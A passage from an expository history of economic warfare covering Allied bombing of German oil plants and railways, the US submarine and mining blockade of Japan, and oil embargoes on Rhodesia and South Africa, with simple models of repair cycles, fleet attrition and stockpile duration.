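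The raids also damaged the supply of explosives. The synthetic oil plants were by far the largest producers of nitrogen. Germany's nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to 20,000 by the end of the year. As in the First World War, the government took nitrogen from farmers first. It had given agriculture 54% of the supply for the 1943–44 crop year, planned to give it 25% the next year, and then cut that to nothing. By the end of 1944 there was little left to take from farmers, and munitions workers were mixing rock salt into the filling of shells.

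### Geilenberg's repair crews

Speer put Edmund Geilenberg, who had run munitions production, in charge of repairs, with first claim on workers and materials. Geilenberg inspected the bombed plants himself and took skilled men from locomotive and tank factories. He had 150,000 workers by 1 September and 350,000 by late autumn, most of them foreign forced labourers. His workers also began building small and underground plants, but he had to use equipment meant for them to repair the bombed plants. The new plants were unfinished when the war ended.

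The largest synthetic oil plant was Leuna, BASF's ammonia works from the First World War. In 1944 it had a thick smoke screen and the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Europe. The Survey used its records to follow the contest between bombers and repair crews:

| Raids on Leuna | Output afterwards |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | Partial production after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Restarted on 3 June; 75% of capacity by early July |
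| 7 July | Restarted after 2 days; 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Restarted after 3 days; 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, 24 August, 11, 13 and 28 September, 7 October | None until 14 October |
| 2 November (a small raid) | 28% by 20 November |
| Six heavy raids in November and December | 15% in January 1945 |

From the first raid to the end of the war, Leuna's production averaged 9% of capacity. Keeping it there took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, about 50% more than the Allies dropped in the entire ball-bearing campaign. Much of that tonnage missed because crews often had to bomb through cloud or smoke.

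### How often to return

Suppose a plant stands idle for $D$ weeks after each raid and then works normally until the next one, and that raids come every $T$ weeks. Its output, as a share of normal, is

$$1-\frac{D}{T}$$

as long as $T$ is longer than $D$. If repairs take six weeks, raids every twelve weeks leave half of the plant's output and raids every eight weeks leave a quarter. Raids every six weeks leave none. Parramore reports that Geilenberg's crews restored plants to full production in six to eight weeks at most, and that bombers put them out of action again within two or three. A plant that was down for seven weeks and working for two and a half would keep 26% of its output.

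Leuna did better than this between raids, because part of it could restart within days. If output instead climbs steadily from zero to normal over $R$ weeks, and the bombers return before it gets there, the average is

$$\frac{T}{2R}$$

If a bombed plant's output recovers steadily over six weeks, raids every six weeks leave it with an average of half its normal output, and raids every three weeks leave a quarter. Raids every six weeks would stop output entirely only if the plant made nothing until it was fully repaired. A planner who counts only the time to full repair will therefore send the bombers back too late. A plant that looks wrecked in aerial photographs might already be making some fuel.

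The relevant interval is between successful raids. To hit each of 13 plants every six weeks, the bombers need just over two successful raids a week. If cloud or smoke spoils half their raids, they must fly more than four a week. Bad weather from October lengthened the gaps between successful raids, and Germany's total oil output rose by a fifth between September and November. Parramore thinks that with clear skies the industry could have collapsed in October or November instead of January.

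Harrison writes that repeated bombing could have stopped the Germans from rebuilding their oil plants, but that the Allies did not do this. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that they kept the Leuna plant shut for eleven weeks. The Survey's criticism that the attacks on oil should have started sooner and come more often is easier to defend.

### Why oil was a better target than ball bearings

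The first difference was that the bombers could return to a target soon after attacking it. After their losses over Schweinfurt in October 1943, the Americans had stayed away for four months. At the end of June 1944, the American and British air forces had about 4,400 heavy bombers and long-range fighters to protect them. Raids on oil plants still met resistance, but on 20 June the Eighth Air Force lost 48 of the 1,361 heavy bombers it sent, or under 4%. The Allies could not have bombed Leuna every two weeks with the force they had in 1943, however well they understood its importance.

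German engineers could replace many ball bearings with plain bearings, but synthetic petrol was already a substitute for fuel made from imported oil. Germany had built the plants before the war in case a blockade stopped those imports. By 1944 it had few inessential uses of fuel left to cut. Because it had fuel stocks, the shortage took months to reach its full effect.

The plants were also easier to disable. They were large, complicated and difficult to divide among small sites, and modest damage to a critical part could stop production. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, they usually stood outside cities, where they showed up better on radar than refineries did. But Allied intelligence had trouble finding the small plants Geilenberg was building, so a longer war might have made oil a harder target.

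Germany was also losing its other main source of oil, the refineries around Ploesti in Romania, which supplied about a quarter of its petroleum. American bombing cut their output from 186,000 tons a month to 81,000 in May, while British aircraft mined the Danube, the route for barges carrying the oil. The Soviet army took Ploesti in August. The political scientist Robert Pape and the historian John Mosier argue that losing the Ploesti oilfields crippled Germany's fuel supply more than the bombing did.

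Parramore, a retired American air force officer, rejects this, and the dates support him. The synthetic plants' output of aviation petrol had fallen by 83% by July, while Germany still held Romania. The Soviet advance also mattered, because Geilenberg could otherwise have repaired the Romanian refineries and the Allies would have had to keep bombing them. Once Soviet troops were in Romania, Germany had almost no other source of fuel when a synthetic plant went down.

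### Railways, canals and coal

Allied bombers attacked transport inside Germany only sporadically before September 1944. Then they attacked marshalling yards, bridges, tracks and moving trains across western Germany on a huge scale. On 23 September they blocked the Dortmund–Ems and Mittelland canals, which linked the Ruhr to the north coast and central Germany. In October a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, and the wreckage closed the Rhine.

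Repair crews could quickly restore a single line, and trains could go around a single broken bridge, but there were now too many breaks to repair or avoid. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 700,000 in late October, 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 in early March.

Deliveries of parts and semi-finished goods were disrupted first. These goods travelled in small lots, which railwaymen had to sort in the marshalling yards, whereas coal could go in whole trainloads. The disruption was especially bad for the dispersed factories, which depended on parts from many places. The parts for a fighter could be finished and undamaged in a dozen villages, with no way to bring them together.

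Coal deliveries, on which nearly everything else depended, held up longer. The railways of the Essen district, which carried most of the Ruhr's coal, supplied 21,400 coal cars a day at the beginning of 1944, 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. By February almost no coal was leaving the Ruhr. The railways seized coal from their own customers to keep their locomotives running. Even so, their reserve shrank from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February, and some locomotives in southern Germany stood idle. Steel output in the Ruhr had fallen by 80% between June and the end of 1944, partly because heavy raids had cut off the mills' gas, water and electricity.

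The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. The British team found good evidence that bombing caused the railways' decline. Freight traffic fell steeply in the 23 railway districts that the Allies bombed heavily and did not fall in the eight they left alone. The team also found that war production fell one or two months after rail traffic did. That evidence is weaker, since it rests on ten monthly figures from a time when Germany was losing on every front. Harrison still finds the transport explanation convincing, because no other service could replace the railways and canals. American attacks on Japanese shipping had a similar effect.

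The American and British survey teams disagreed about why Germany ran out of fuel. The Americans mostly credited the raids on oil plants. The British thought the attack on the railways mattered more, because it cut off the plants' supplies and stopped Germany from distributing its remaining stocks. Solly Zuckerman, who led the British team, had argued for bombing railways during the war, so he had a reputation to defend. Some synthetic plants in the Ruhr did stop as the railway raids intensified, but Parramore found no records showing whether they had run out of coal.

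By September, synthetic fuel output had fallen by 95%, before the attack on German railways had done much damage. Railway damage therefore cannot explain the first collapse in fuel output, though it may explain why output did not recover further in the winter. It better explains the decline in the rest of industry, whose total output held up fairly well until November and then fell sharply in December.

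## Cutting transport instead of one input: the blockade of Japan, 1942–1945

By the middle of 1942 Japan had seized most of the raw materials it had gone to war for, including a replacement for the oil it lost in the embargo of 1941. But oil from the Dutch East Indies, iron ore from China and rice from Southeast Asia all had to cross the sea. The United States could therefore sink the ships that carried all of them, and did not need to work out which material Japanese industry could least do without.

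### A country that ran on ships

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) estimates that before the war Japan imported a fifth of its calories and about a third of its industrial raw materials. Ships also carried most of its domestic trade. The main coalfields were on Kyushu and Hokkaido, at opposite ends of the country, while most of the factories were on the south-east coast of Honshu, the largest island. Only two main railway lines ran the length of Honshu.

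Japan's merchant fleet had almost no spare capacity. At the end of 1938, Japanese owners had laid up only 0.3% of their ships, compared with 3% in Britain and 10% in the United States. Foreign ships had carried nearly half of Japan's foreign trade, and Japan gradually lost the use of them before Pearl Harbor. It entered the war with 6 million tons of steel merchant ships over 500 tons each, and captured another 823,000 tons. The army and navy took almost 4.1 million of the 6 million tons, which left 1.9 million for the civilian economy.

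Shipping was Japan's scarcest resource, but the country failed to use it where it was needed most. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities each ran their own ships, and empty vessels passed one another in opposite directions for most of the war. Ships that had taken soldiers south could have brought bauxite home, but they usually didn't.

### Faulty torpedoes and the wrong targets

Before the war, the US and Japanese navies had mainly prepared for a decisive battle between fleets. After Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unlimited submarine and air attacks on Japan, partly because it had lost so much of its Pacific Fleet. At first, its torpedoes often failed to explode because their detonators and depth sensors were faulty. Okazaki and Okubo say the navy fixed these problems in early 1943. It also had only about 35 submarines on patrol in the Pacific at the end of 1942, and their first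 priority was enemy warships.

Even this weak campaign did more damage than Japan had planned for. The Japanese military had told ministers in October 1941 to expect merchant losses of 800,000 to 1 million tons a year, or at most 250,000 a quarter. Japan lost 300,000–400,000 tons of cargo ships in each of the last two quarters of 1942, and over 600,000 in the third quarter of 1943.

American submarines averaged 77 attacks a month in the first half of 1943 and 172 in the second half of 1944. They began to hunt in groups, and patrol aircraft helped them find convoys. In 1943 they sank 1.36 million tons, three quarters of Japan's merchant losses that year.

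The navy did not specifically order submarines to seek out tankers until 1944. The Survey thought an earlier order could have made Japan acutely short of fuel by the end of 1943, a year before it happened. Tankers made up less than a tenth of the fleet, and Japan would have needed time to build more, so the claim is plausible. But tankers were fairly fast and sailed far from American bases, so the submarines might have caught fewer than the Survey assumed.

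### Losses outrun the shipyards

The totals below are approximate because Japanese records were incomplete. They combine the Survey's figures, the official American tally in *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, and Sallagar's (1974) estimate of wartime additions, from *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign (Operation "Starvation")*.

| | Built (million tons) | Lost (million tons) | Share of losses replaced |
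|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 1942 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 24% |
| 1943 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 43% |
| Rest of the war, mainly 1944–45 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 39% |
| Whole war | 3.3 | 8.6 | 38% |

Submarines did most of the damage:

| Cause of loss | Merchant ships | Million tons | Share of tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American submarines | 1,113 | 4.78 | 55% |
| American aircraft | 722 | 2.39 | 28% |
| American mines | 247 | 0.59 | 7% |
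| Other Allied forces, accidents, and mixed or unknown causes | 264 | 0.85 | 10% |

Carrier aircraft could sink far more ships in a few days than submarines, but they attacked merchant shipping only occasionally. In February 1944 they sank 186,000 tons in two days at Truk, a Japanese base in the Caroline Islands, where the threat of submarines had kept ships in harbour. In the autumn of 1944 Japan lost over 1.3 million tons in three months, more than a third of its remaining ships, while trying to hold the Philippines.

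A fleet under steady attack does not necessarily shrink to nothing. If the attacker sinks a share $\lambda$ of it each month and the shipyards deliver $B$ tons, the fleet levels off when the two are equal, at a size of

$$F=\frac{B}{\lambda}$$

In 1943 Japan built about 64,000 tons of shipping a month and lost about 150,000, or 2.7% of a fleet of some 5.5 million tons. If construction and the percentage lost each month had stayed the same, the fleet would eventually have levelled off at about 2.4 million tons. By May 1945 Allied attacks were sinking or seriously damaging 11% of the remaining ships each month. At that rate, even if the yards had still delivered 50,000 tons a month, the fleet would have shrunk to about 450,000 tons, less than a tenth of its 1943 size.

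### Late convoys and hurried ships

Before the war a Japanese naval officer, Atsushi Oi, warned colleagues that capturing oil and bringing it home were separate problems. He did not persuade them, and the navy did not set up a headquarters for escorting merchant ships until November 1943. The chief of the naval staff compared this to calling a doctor after the patient had fallen critically ill. Until about March 1944 only about 25 vessels, many of them worn out, regularly escorted convoys. By the end of the year there were more than 150, but they had poor equipment for detecting submarines, and some merchant ships carried wooden guns for show.

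Convoys also reduced the amount each merchant ship could carry in a year. Ships waited for a convoy to assemble, then sailed at the speed of the slowest. To avoid submarines, convoys kept close to the Chinese coast, where American aircraft could bomb them and mine the shallow water. Some stopped sailing at night. A one-way trip between Japan and Singapore, which had taken less than ten days, sometimes took 24. Ignoring time in port,

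$$\text{cargo delivered}=\text{ships}\times\text{cargo per trip}\times\frac{\text{days available}}{\text{days per trip}}$$

A ship that takes 24 days per voyage instead of 10 delivers only 42% as much cargo in the same period. If half the ships are also gone, the fleet delivers 21% as much. A planner who counts only sinkings will therefore underestimate the damage.

Shipbuilding was Japan's most successful response. In 1942 the navy took control of merchant shipbuilding and assigned each private yard one or two standard designs. Shipyards began to weld hulls and assemble ships from large blocks, and Okazaki found in a separate study that they cut building time by more than half. To save steel and labour, designers left out double bottoms and many of the internal walls that keep a damaged ship afloat. The new ships were therefore more likely to sink when hit, and their engines often broke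 down.

Okazaki and Okubo calculated that Japan's shipping capacity would have collapsed much sooner if the country had not raised its rate of building and converting ships above the 1942 level. But the shipyards took about a third of Japan's steel in 1944, and the steelworks depended on ore and coal that arrived by sea. Steel output peaked in December 1943 and shipbuilding in January 1944. After that, Japan had too little steel to replace ships as fast as they were sunk, and each sinking made it harder to import the ore and coal needed to make more.

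The programme also weakened the fighting navy. Private yards had built more of Japan's warships than the navy's own yards, but warships' share of their output fell sharply. Broadberry and Harrison add that Japan had to divert naval forces from the battles in the Pacific to hunt submarines.

### Operation Starvation

By late March 1945 Japan had about 1.8 million tons of merchant shipping left. Much of it sailed in the Sea of Japan and the Yellow Sea, which Allied submarines and aircraft had not yet made unsafe. American B-29 bombers could reach the ports there from the Mariana Islands, but air force commanders were reluctant to divert them from bombing cities and factories. A small group of naval officers had argued for months that the bombers should drop mines. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the bombers in January, assigned a whole wing to the mining campaign, which the air force named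 Operation Starvation.

The crews flew at night, singly and fairly low, and dropped the mines by parachute into shallow water. The mines lay on the bottom and exploded when they detected a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure it caused. Technicians changed the settings on most of the mines, for example so that a mine exploded only after several ships had passed, which made it harder for the Japanese to know when a channel was clear.

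The first target was the Shimonoseki Strait between Honshu and Kyushu, the last fairly safe way into the Inland Sea and its industrial ports. Later the bombers mined those ports, the harbours on Japan's west coast and finally Korean harbours. Between 27 March and the end of the war they flew 1,528 sorties and laid 12,053 mines, losing 15 aircraft.

Mines can stop traffic without sinking anything, because a port may close until crews have swept it. In the first five weeks, the mines sank or disabled only 18 ships, but American reconnaissance suggested that traffic through the strait had fallen to a quarter of normal. Then Japan needed supplies badly enough to take more risks, and from May to July mines sank or damaged about 80 ships a month.

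Sallagar puts the total sunk or severely damaged at between 700,000 and 1.25 million tons. The lower end is more likely, because the best monthly estimates add up to 672,000 tons. In the official tally, mines laid by army aircraft sank 567,000 tons over the whole war.

The planners learned that a small raid every other night kept ports closed more effectively than a large one once or twice a month. The aircraft had to return before the Japanese finished sweeping the mines, just as the bombers attacking Germany's synthetic oil plants had to return before repairs were finished. However, the regular timetable also let Japanese lookouts predict when to watch for falling mines. Japan eventually used more than 20,000 men against the mines, but it never found a good way to sweep pressure mines.

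By July, traffic through the Shimonoseki Strait was less than a tenth of its March level. The tonnage of ships entering the main industrial ports had fallen from over 800,000 a month to about 250,000. Mines also cut off all but three of the 22 main merchant repair yards, so damaged ships that Japan might once have repaired were now out of service for good. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, since Japan was already running out of ships and fuel. Sallagar calls the mining the final blow to a fleet that other weapons had mostly destroyed.

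### What stopped arriving

| | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of 16 bulk goods, including coal, iron ore and rice | 20 million tons in 1941 | 10 million in 1944; 2.7 million in the first half of 1945 |
| Steel production | 700,000 tons in December 1943 | 300,000 tons in June 1945 |
| Oil imports | Peaked in August 1943 | Stopped in April 1945 |
| Food per person per day | About 2,000 calories before the war | 1,680 calories in summer 1945 |

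Japan coped with the loss of American scrap metal for several years. It collected metal at home, eventually even from households, and more than doubled the domestic supply of scrap between 1939 and 1943. Steelmakers also used more pig iron, which is made from ore. Much of the ore came from China, by a shorter and safer route than the one to Southeast Asia, and the total supply stayed fairly high until 1944.

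Oil had to travel further than many of Japan's other imports, and by 1945 Japan had used up its stocks and depended on new shipments. Fuel shortages kept even merchant ships in port, so the loss of tankers also reduced the number of cargo ships Japan could use. American bombers attacked Japan's oil industry too, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that this mostly duplicated what sinking ships had already achieved.

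Japan could not easily replace the missing food, because its farmers needed imported fertiliser. The fish catch fell by more than half as the navy took boats, fuel ran short and there was too little hemp for nets. The drop from 2,000 calories to 1,680 was only 16%, but Japanese diets were already meagre. Miners and other essential workers received extra rations, so many other people must have eaten less than the average.

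Some of this hardship had other causes. Food consumption had been falling since 1937, when Japan began its full-scale war in China. A government survey in December 1943 found that children born in 1931 were growing more slowly than those born in 1924 in industrial areas, but not in farming and fishing areas.

Between 1940 and 1944, Japan's imports fell by 55% after adjusting for prices, while its gross national product fell by less than 1%. Okazaki and Okubo take this as a sign of how well Japan adapted. They are partly right, but gross national product includes every new ship without subtracting those that were sunk. It also includes weapons, which Japan was producing at the expense of civilians.

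In April 1945 the Japanese government, afraid of unrest, decided to use almost all its remaining shipping for food and salt, giving up most of the raw materials for its industry. By the surrender Japan had only 650,000 tons of serviceable steel ships in home and nearby waters. In August they carried less than 8% as much cargo as the fleet had at its peak in October 1942.

### Would the blockade alone have ended the war?

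Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, nine days after the first atomic bomb. In between, the United States dropped a second bomb and the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria, one of Japan's last overseas sources of supply. The dates alone don't show how much the blockade, the bombs and the invasion each contributed to the surrender.

The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in its summary report, which Sallagar quotes, that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan for an invasion. Sallagar agrees that the atomic bombs hastened the end by only weeks or months. But the Survey's forecast assumes the fire raids on Japanese cities as well as the blockade. Prince Konoye, a former prime minister, told American investigators that the air attacks on shipping and the mining had been as effective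 as the bombing of industry. These opinions are fairly good evidence that Japan could not have held out much longer against blockade and bombing together, but much weaker evidence about what the blockade would have achieved alone.

The best argument for the blockade is that Japan had already sacrificed its war industry to feed its people, and Sallagar thinks widespread starvation was only weeks or months away. But the government fought on for four months after oil imports stopped, and its police kept control of the population until the end. Hunger does not force a surrender if the hungry have no say in it. The blockade would probably have left Japan unable to fight anywhere but at home. It is much less certain that its leaders would have surrendered before a famine, and waiting to find out would have killed many civilians.

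The Survey thought the Americans could have brought the surrender forward by attacking Japan's railways too. It estimated that 650 B-29 sorties (less than half the number in the whole mining campaign) and a carrier raid on the train ferries from Hokkaido could have cut the main lines, and that keeping them cut would have taken a similar effort every month. The estimate may be too low, since German crews often reopened single lines quickly. But Japan had few alternative routes and had not even stockpiled timber for repairing bridges. The Survey admitted that it could only guess at the effect on Japan's leaders.

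### When a blockade of transport can work

An attack on transport does the most damage when the target's substitutes travel by the same route as the goods they replace. German engineers could replace ball bearings with plain bearings made at home. Japan could replace imported scrap with pig iron, and imported rice with food grown at home, but much of the ore and fertiliser this required also came by sea. A planner should trace the route of each likely substitute as well as the original good.

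Cutting transport also works only if the target has no other way to move its goods. Japan used railways in Korea and northern China to shorten the sea crossing, but no railway could reach the home islands. Iran, by contrast, can keep some trade moving by truck during a naval blockade.

The denying side has to destroy transport faster than the target can replace it, and keep doing so after the target reorganises its shipyards. Japan more than tripled its shipbuilding between 1941 and 1943 but still replaced less than half of its 1943 losses. If the United States had kept sinking ships at the 1942 rate, Japan's later output would have more than covered its losses.

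The denying side can keep up its attack only if it can bear its own losses. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States lost 52 submarines, about a fifth of the force, and 3,505 crew members. The losses were terrible for the crews, but the navy could replace the boats, and it sank about 92,000 tons of merchant shipping for each one it lost. The mining campaign lost one aircraft in every 100 sorties, a far lower rate than in the Schweinfurt raids.

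A blockade on this scale also needs an army and a battle fleet. Harrison concludes from both world wars that economic and military measures work together and cannot replace each other. The B-29s could mine Japan's ports because American troops had captured the Marianas in 1944. The fighting also forced Japan to send merchant ships to places it might otherwise have avoided, such as the Solomon Islands, where it lost most of the ships carrying reinforcements.

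## Holding an embargo for decades: Rhodesia and South Africa

Japan's oil imports stopped less than four years after Pearl Harbor because the United States had sunk so many of its tankers. Rhodesia was under an oil embargo for fourteen years and South Africa for about twenty, and neither ran out of oil. Much of the world wanted majority rule to replace their white-minority governments, but no country was willing to blockade all the ports that supplied them.

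### "Weeks rather than months"

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Britain ruled out an invasion, and the United Nations called on its members to stop supplying oil. In January 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, predicted that sanctions might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months", but it lasted until December 1979.

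*The Beira Patrol* (Mobley, 2002) attributes Wilson's optimism partly to a belief that South Africa and Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony, would respect the embargo. But British intelligence had advised in October 1965 that even a full trade embargo would not cripple Rhodesia by itself, though long and severe pressure might eventually turn white voters against Smith.

Rhodesia had no coast, so its oil had to come through its neighbours. It could come by pipeline from the Mozambican port of Beira to a refinery at Umtali, by rail from the port of Lourenço Marques, or overland from South Africa. By February 1966 road tankers were already arriving from South Africa, but the British government worried most about Beira, where the arrival of a ship would make headlines. On 5 April the Greek tanker *Joanna V* sailed into the port with a British frigate beside it. The frigate could not use force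 because Greece had refused permission. Four days later the UN Security Council authorised Britain alone to stop tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia, and only those bound for Beira.

The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira for nine years. Hansard (1975) records a minister calling the patrol "completely effective" at keeping oil from reaching Rhodesia through the port. That was true, but the Umtali refinery had refined no oil since January 1966, and Rhodesia was getting its fuel by other routes. In September 1966 the British government estimated that 220,000 gallons a day were reaching the country, when it needed only 200,000 under strict rationing.

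The navy would have needed fifteen frigates and £1.5 million a month to watch Lourenço Marques as well, and oil could still have come through South Africa. Blockading every port in both countries would have taken seven aircraft carriers and at least sixty frigates, counting those needed for rotation. Britain also had a commercial reason to avoid confronting South Africa, which was its fourth-largest customer, according to Time's *United Nations Sanctions Against Rhodesia*.

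Yet Britain could not easily end the patrol, because it had drafted the UN resolution itself and stopping would have looked like abandoning sanctions. The navy left only when Mozambique became independent in June 1975. Mobley cites an estimate that the patrol cost £100 million, which looks too high. In Hansard (1970) the navy minister, David Owen, put the running cost of the ships and aircraft at £2.75 million a year, which would come to about £25 million over nine years. He said Britain would have spent this money wherever the ships and aircraft were. The extra cost by then was only £1.75 million.

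### The oil companies' swap

In 1977 Owen, by then foreign secretary, appointed the lawyer Thomas Bingham to find out how Rhodesia had been getting its oil. *Report on the supply of petroleum and petroleum products to Rhodesia* (Bingham and Gray, 1978) found that Shell and BP had supplied Rhodesia in breach of sanctions. From 1967 to 1971 they used a swap in which the French company Total delivered oil to Rhodesia, and Shell and BP compensated Total with oil in South Africa. Owen recalled in the Zimbabwean publication *The Insider* that the companies had told the British government about the swap in 1968, and that the government had taken no steps towards a prosecution.

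Wilson told Parliament in 1978 that successive prime ministers had not known what was going on. He also cited a newspaper report that one of the two companies had kept supplying Rhodesia through another exchange until four days before Bingham's report came out (Wilson, 1978, *Harold Wilson*).

The swap worked like the Dutch food trade in the First World War, when imported food stayed in the Netherlands and Dutch farmers sold their own produce to Germany. Tracing British oil could not stop it, because the oil that reached Rhodesia was no longer British. The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Memorandum on Oil Sanctions and Rhodesia* (1978) proposed a remedy similar to the Allied import quotas. It asked Britain to make the companies limit their sales to South Africa to the level before Rhodesia declared independence. But South Africa's own demand had grown since 1965, so this would have been a partial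 embargo on South Africa, which few governments wanted. Mlambo, in *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*, concludes that most countries either broke the sanctions on Rhodesia or did little to enforce them.

### South Africa loses Iran's oil

Arab oil producers put an embargo on South Africa in 1973. It did little harm at first, because Iran kept selling. Mills, in *The Mossgas Legacy*, says the Shah's government supplied around 95% of South Africa's oil. Higher oil prices had also helped to push up the price of gold, South Africa's main export, as Time's *South Africa* explained. The Iranian revolution of 1979 ended Iran's oil sales to South Africa. P. W. Botha, prime minister at the time, later said that the country had at times had "enough oil for only a week".

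South Africa bought oil through middlemen. Mills puts their usual commission at about 20%, but at times in the late 1970s South Africa paid 70% above the world price. *Oil Fuels Apartheid* (1985), a statement by South Africa's main liberation movement, the ANC, and its Namibian ally SWAPO, draws on a confidential South African investigation that named two of the traders, John Deuss and Marc Rich. Deuss contracted to supply four million tons a year for three years and later another two million, and Rich agreed to deliver seventeen cargoes in a year. A third broker, Marino Chiavelli, earned $7.5 million a month from one deal in 1980, according to Koch's *How Chiavelli earned his tax free millions* (1995).

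Secrecy also made it easier to cheat the government. Its Strategic Fuel Fund bought a cargo of stolen crude from the tanker *Salem*, whose crew then sank the ship as part of an insurance fraud. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. oil buyers spent too much* reported the opposition leader's 1984 allegation that the fund had paid suppliers 310 million rand more than their contracts required.

Tankers carrying oil to South Africa changed names, kept radio silence and declared false destinations, much as shadow tankers do now. In 1979 Dutch campaigners set up the Shipping Research Bureau to identify them. It searched shipping records for tankers that had left an oil port loaded and reappeared empty after about as long as a trip to South Africa would take. Its reports named the ships, companies and countries involved, and inlichtingendiensten.nl, a Dutch website on intelligence services, says they became a key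 source for a UN monitoring group set up in 1986. Publicity could embarrass a shipowner and make the next voyage more expensive, but there was no naval blockade off Durban to stop the tankers.

### Turning coal into petrol

South Africa had almost no oil but plenty of coal. The state-backed company Sasol converted the coal into liquid fuel with a process that Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch had developed in Germany in the 1920s.

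The plant first heats coal with steam and oxygen under pressure. Some of the coal burns to provide heat, and the rest reacts with the steam to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen:

$$\mathrm{C + H_2O \rightarrow CO + H_2}$$

The next stage needs about two parts of hydrogen to one of carbon monoxide, so some of the carbon monoxide has to react with more steam, which makes extra hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The plant then removes tar, carbon dioxide and sulphur from the gas, because sulphur would ruin the catalyst. Finally the gas passes over hot iron, where the carbon atoms join into chains:

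$$n\,\mathrm{CO} + (2n+1)\,\mathrm{H_2} \rightarrow \mathrm{C}_n\mathrm{H}_{2n+2} + n\,\mathrm{H_2O}$$

A refinery separates the chains, sending those of about eight carbon atoms into petrol and longer ones into diesel. Making fuel this way is wasteful. For an eight-carbon chain, almost half the hydrogen ends up in water instead of fuel, and much of the coal's carbon leaves as carbon dioxide.

The CIA's *South Africa* (1985) gives the capacity of the three plants:

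| Plant | Opened | Capacity (barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Sasol 1 | 1955 | 14,000 |
| Sasol 2 | 1980 | 45,000 |
| Sasol 3 | 1982 | 45,000 |

Together they could meet 30–40% of South Africa's demand for liquid fuel. They produced too little diesel, and the ANC put their actual output in 1984 at only about 85,000 barrels a day.

The ANC also says the plants and their associated facilities cost more than $10 billion. In 1990, when crude cost $18 a barrel, Sasol's chief executive put its production cost at $23. The government gave Sasol protection worth 8.5 cents a litre, or about 13.50 rand a barrel, nearly a third of the price of imported crude. If the $23 leaves out the cost of building the plants, interest and depreciation at 10% a year would add $26 a barrel at full capacity.

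### How long the stockpile would have lasted

South Africa also stored crude in large tanks and disused coal mines. The CIA estimated the reserve at more than 230 million barrels in 1985 and 200 million in 1986. The Mail & Guardian later reported that it peaked at only 150 million, in about 1989.

The formula from the ball-bearing case shows how the reserve and the Sasol plants worked together. Suppose South Africa used 300,000 barrels a day and Sasol could supply 35% of that. The CIA's 230 million barrels equal 25 months of normal use, so after a complete cut-off of imports they would have lasted

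$$T=\frac{25}{1-0.35}\approx 39\text{ months}$$

or 56 months if the country cut its consumption by a fifth. Without Sasol, the same saving would have stretched the reserve only from 25 months to 31. With 150 million barrels and Sasol, the figures are 25 months and 37. Even the lower estimate would have given South Africa time to build a fourth coal-to-oil plant, which the CIA thought might take as little as two years.

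### The yearly bill

The ANC estimated South Africa's recurring costs of securing oil at more than $1.99 billion a year, which exceeded the 1984 military budget. Mills cites a Shipping Research Bureau study that found the embargo cost almost as much as the crude itself. Both estimates came from campaigners with a reason to show that the embargo hurt, so a separate estimate is worth building.

According to the CIA, crude oil made up about $2.2 billion, or 15%, of South Africa's $14.8 billion of imports in 1984. The other assumptions are a normal oil price of $28 a barrel, a 20% premium, a stockpile of 200 million barrels, and a charge of 10% a year on the money tied up in the plants and the stockpile.

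| Item | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Premium on imported crude | 0.4 |
| Capital cost of the Sasol plants | 1.0 |
| Cost of holding the stockpile | 0.6 |
| Saving from running Sasol at $23 a barrel instead of buying crude at $28 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The total is about 80% of the crude bill and 3% of South Africa's GDP in 1985, so the campaigners' figures look plausible. With a charge of 5% instead of 10%, the total would be about $1 billion. A lower oil price would not have helped much. At half the price, the premium and the stockpile would have cost less, but Sasol would have been producing at a loss, so the total would still have been about $1.8 billion.

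The premium South Africa paid to middlemen accounts for only a fifth of the bill. The rest paid for protection against a complete cut-off, which never came. At a 20% premium, imported crude cost $33.60 a barrel, so Sasol's three plants could save at most $400 million a year and would have taken 25 years to repay $10 billion. The government must therefore have feared something much worse than paying the premium.

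### Who paid

Leigh Gardner and Martine Mariotti found in *From Condemnation to Action?* (2026) that economic and political institutions in Rhodesia and South Africa allowed white elites to shift many of the costs of sanctions onto African workers. The elites accepted isolation to keep power. Broadberry and Harrison note in their summary of the chapter that some even profited, by buying the assets of departing foreign firms cheaply or by taking part in state projects to replace imports.

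Ordinary people paid the oil premium through the price of fuel. Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid* explains that the government compensated oil companies for the premium and recovered the money through fuel levies. The CIA's *South Africa* (1986) described other ways to shift the burden, such as cutting planned social spending, taxing food again and employing fewer black workers in government. The CIA expected these measures to protect white living standards fairly well.

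### What ended the two regimes

The guerrilla war mattered more than oil in Rhodesia. In Hansard (1978), the Conservative politician Douglas Hurd, just back from a visit, said that Rhodesians had found a way to live with sanctions but not with the war. A short visit is limited evidence, but the fuel figures support his claim about sanctions. Sanctions still made the war harder to afford. Bringing oil by rail from Lourenço Marques cost more foreign currency than using the Beira pipeline, and Rhodesia lost the Mozambican routes when Mozambique closed the border in March 1976.

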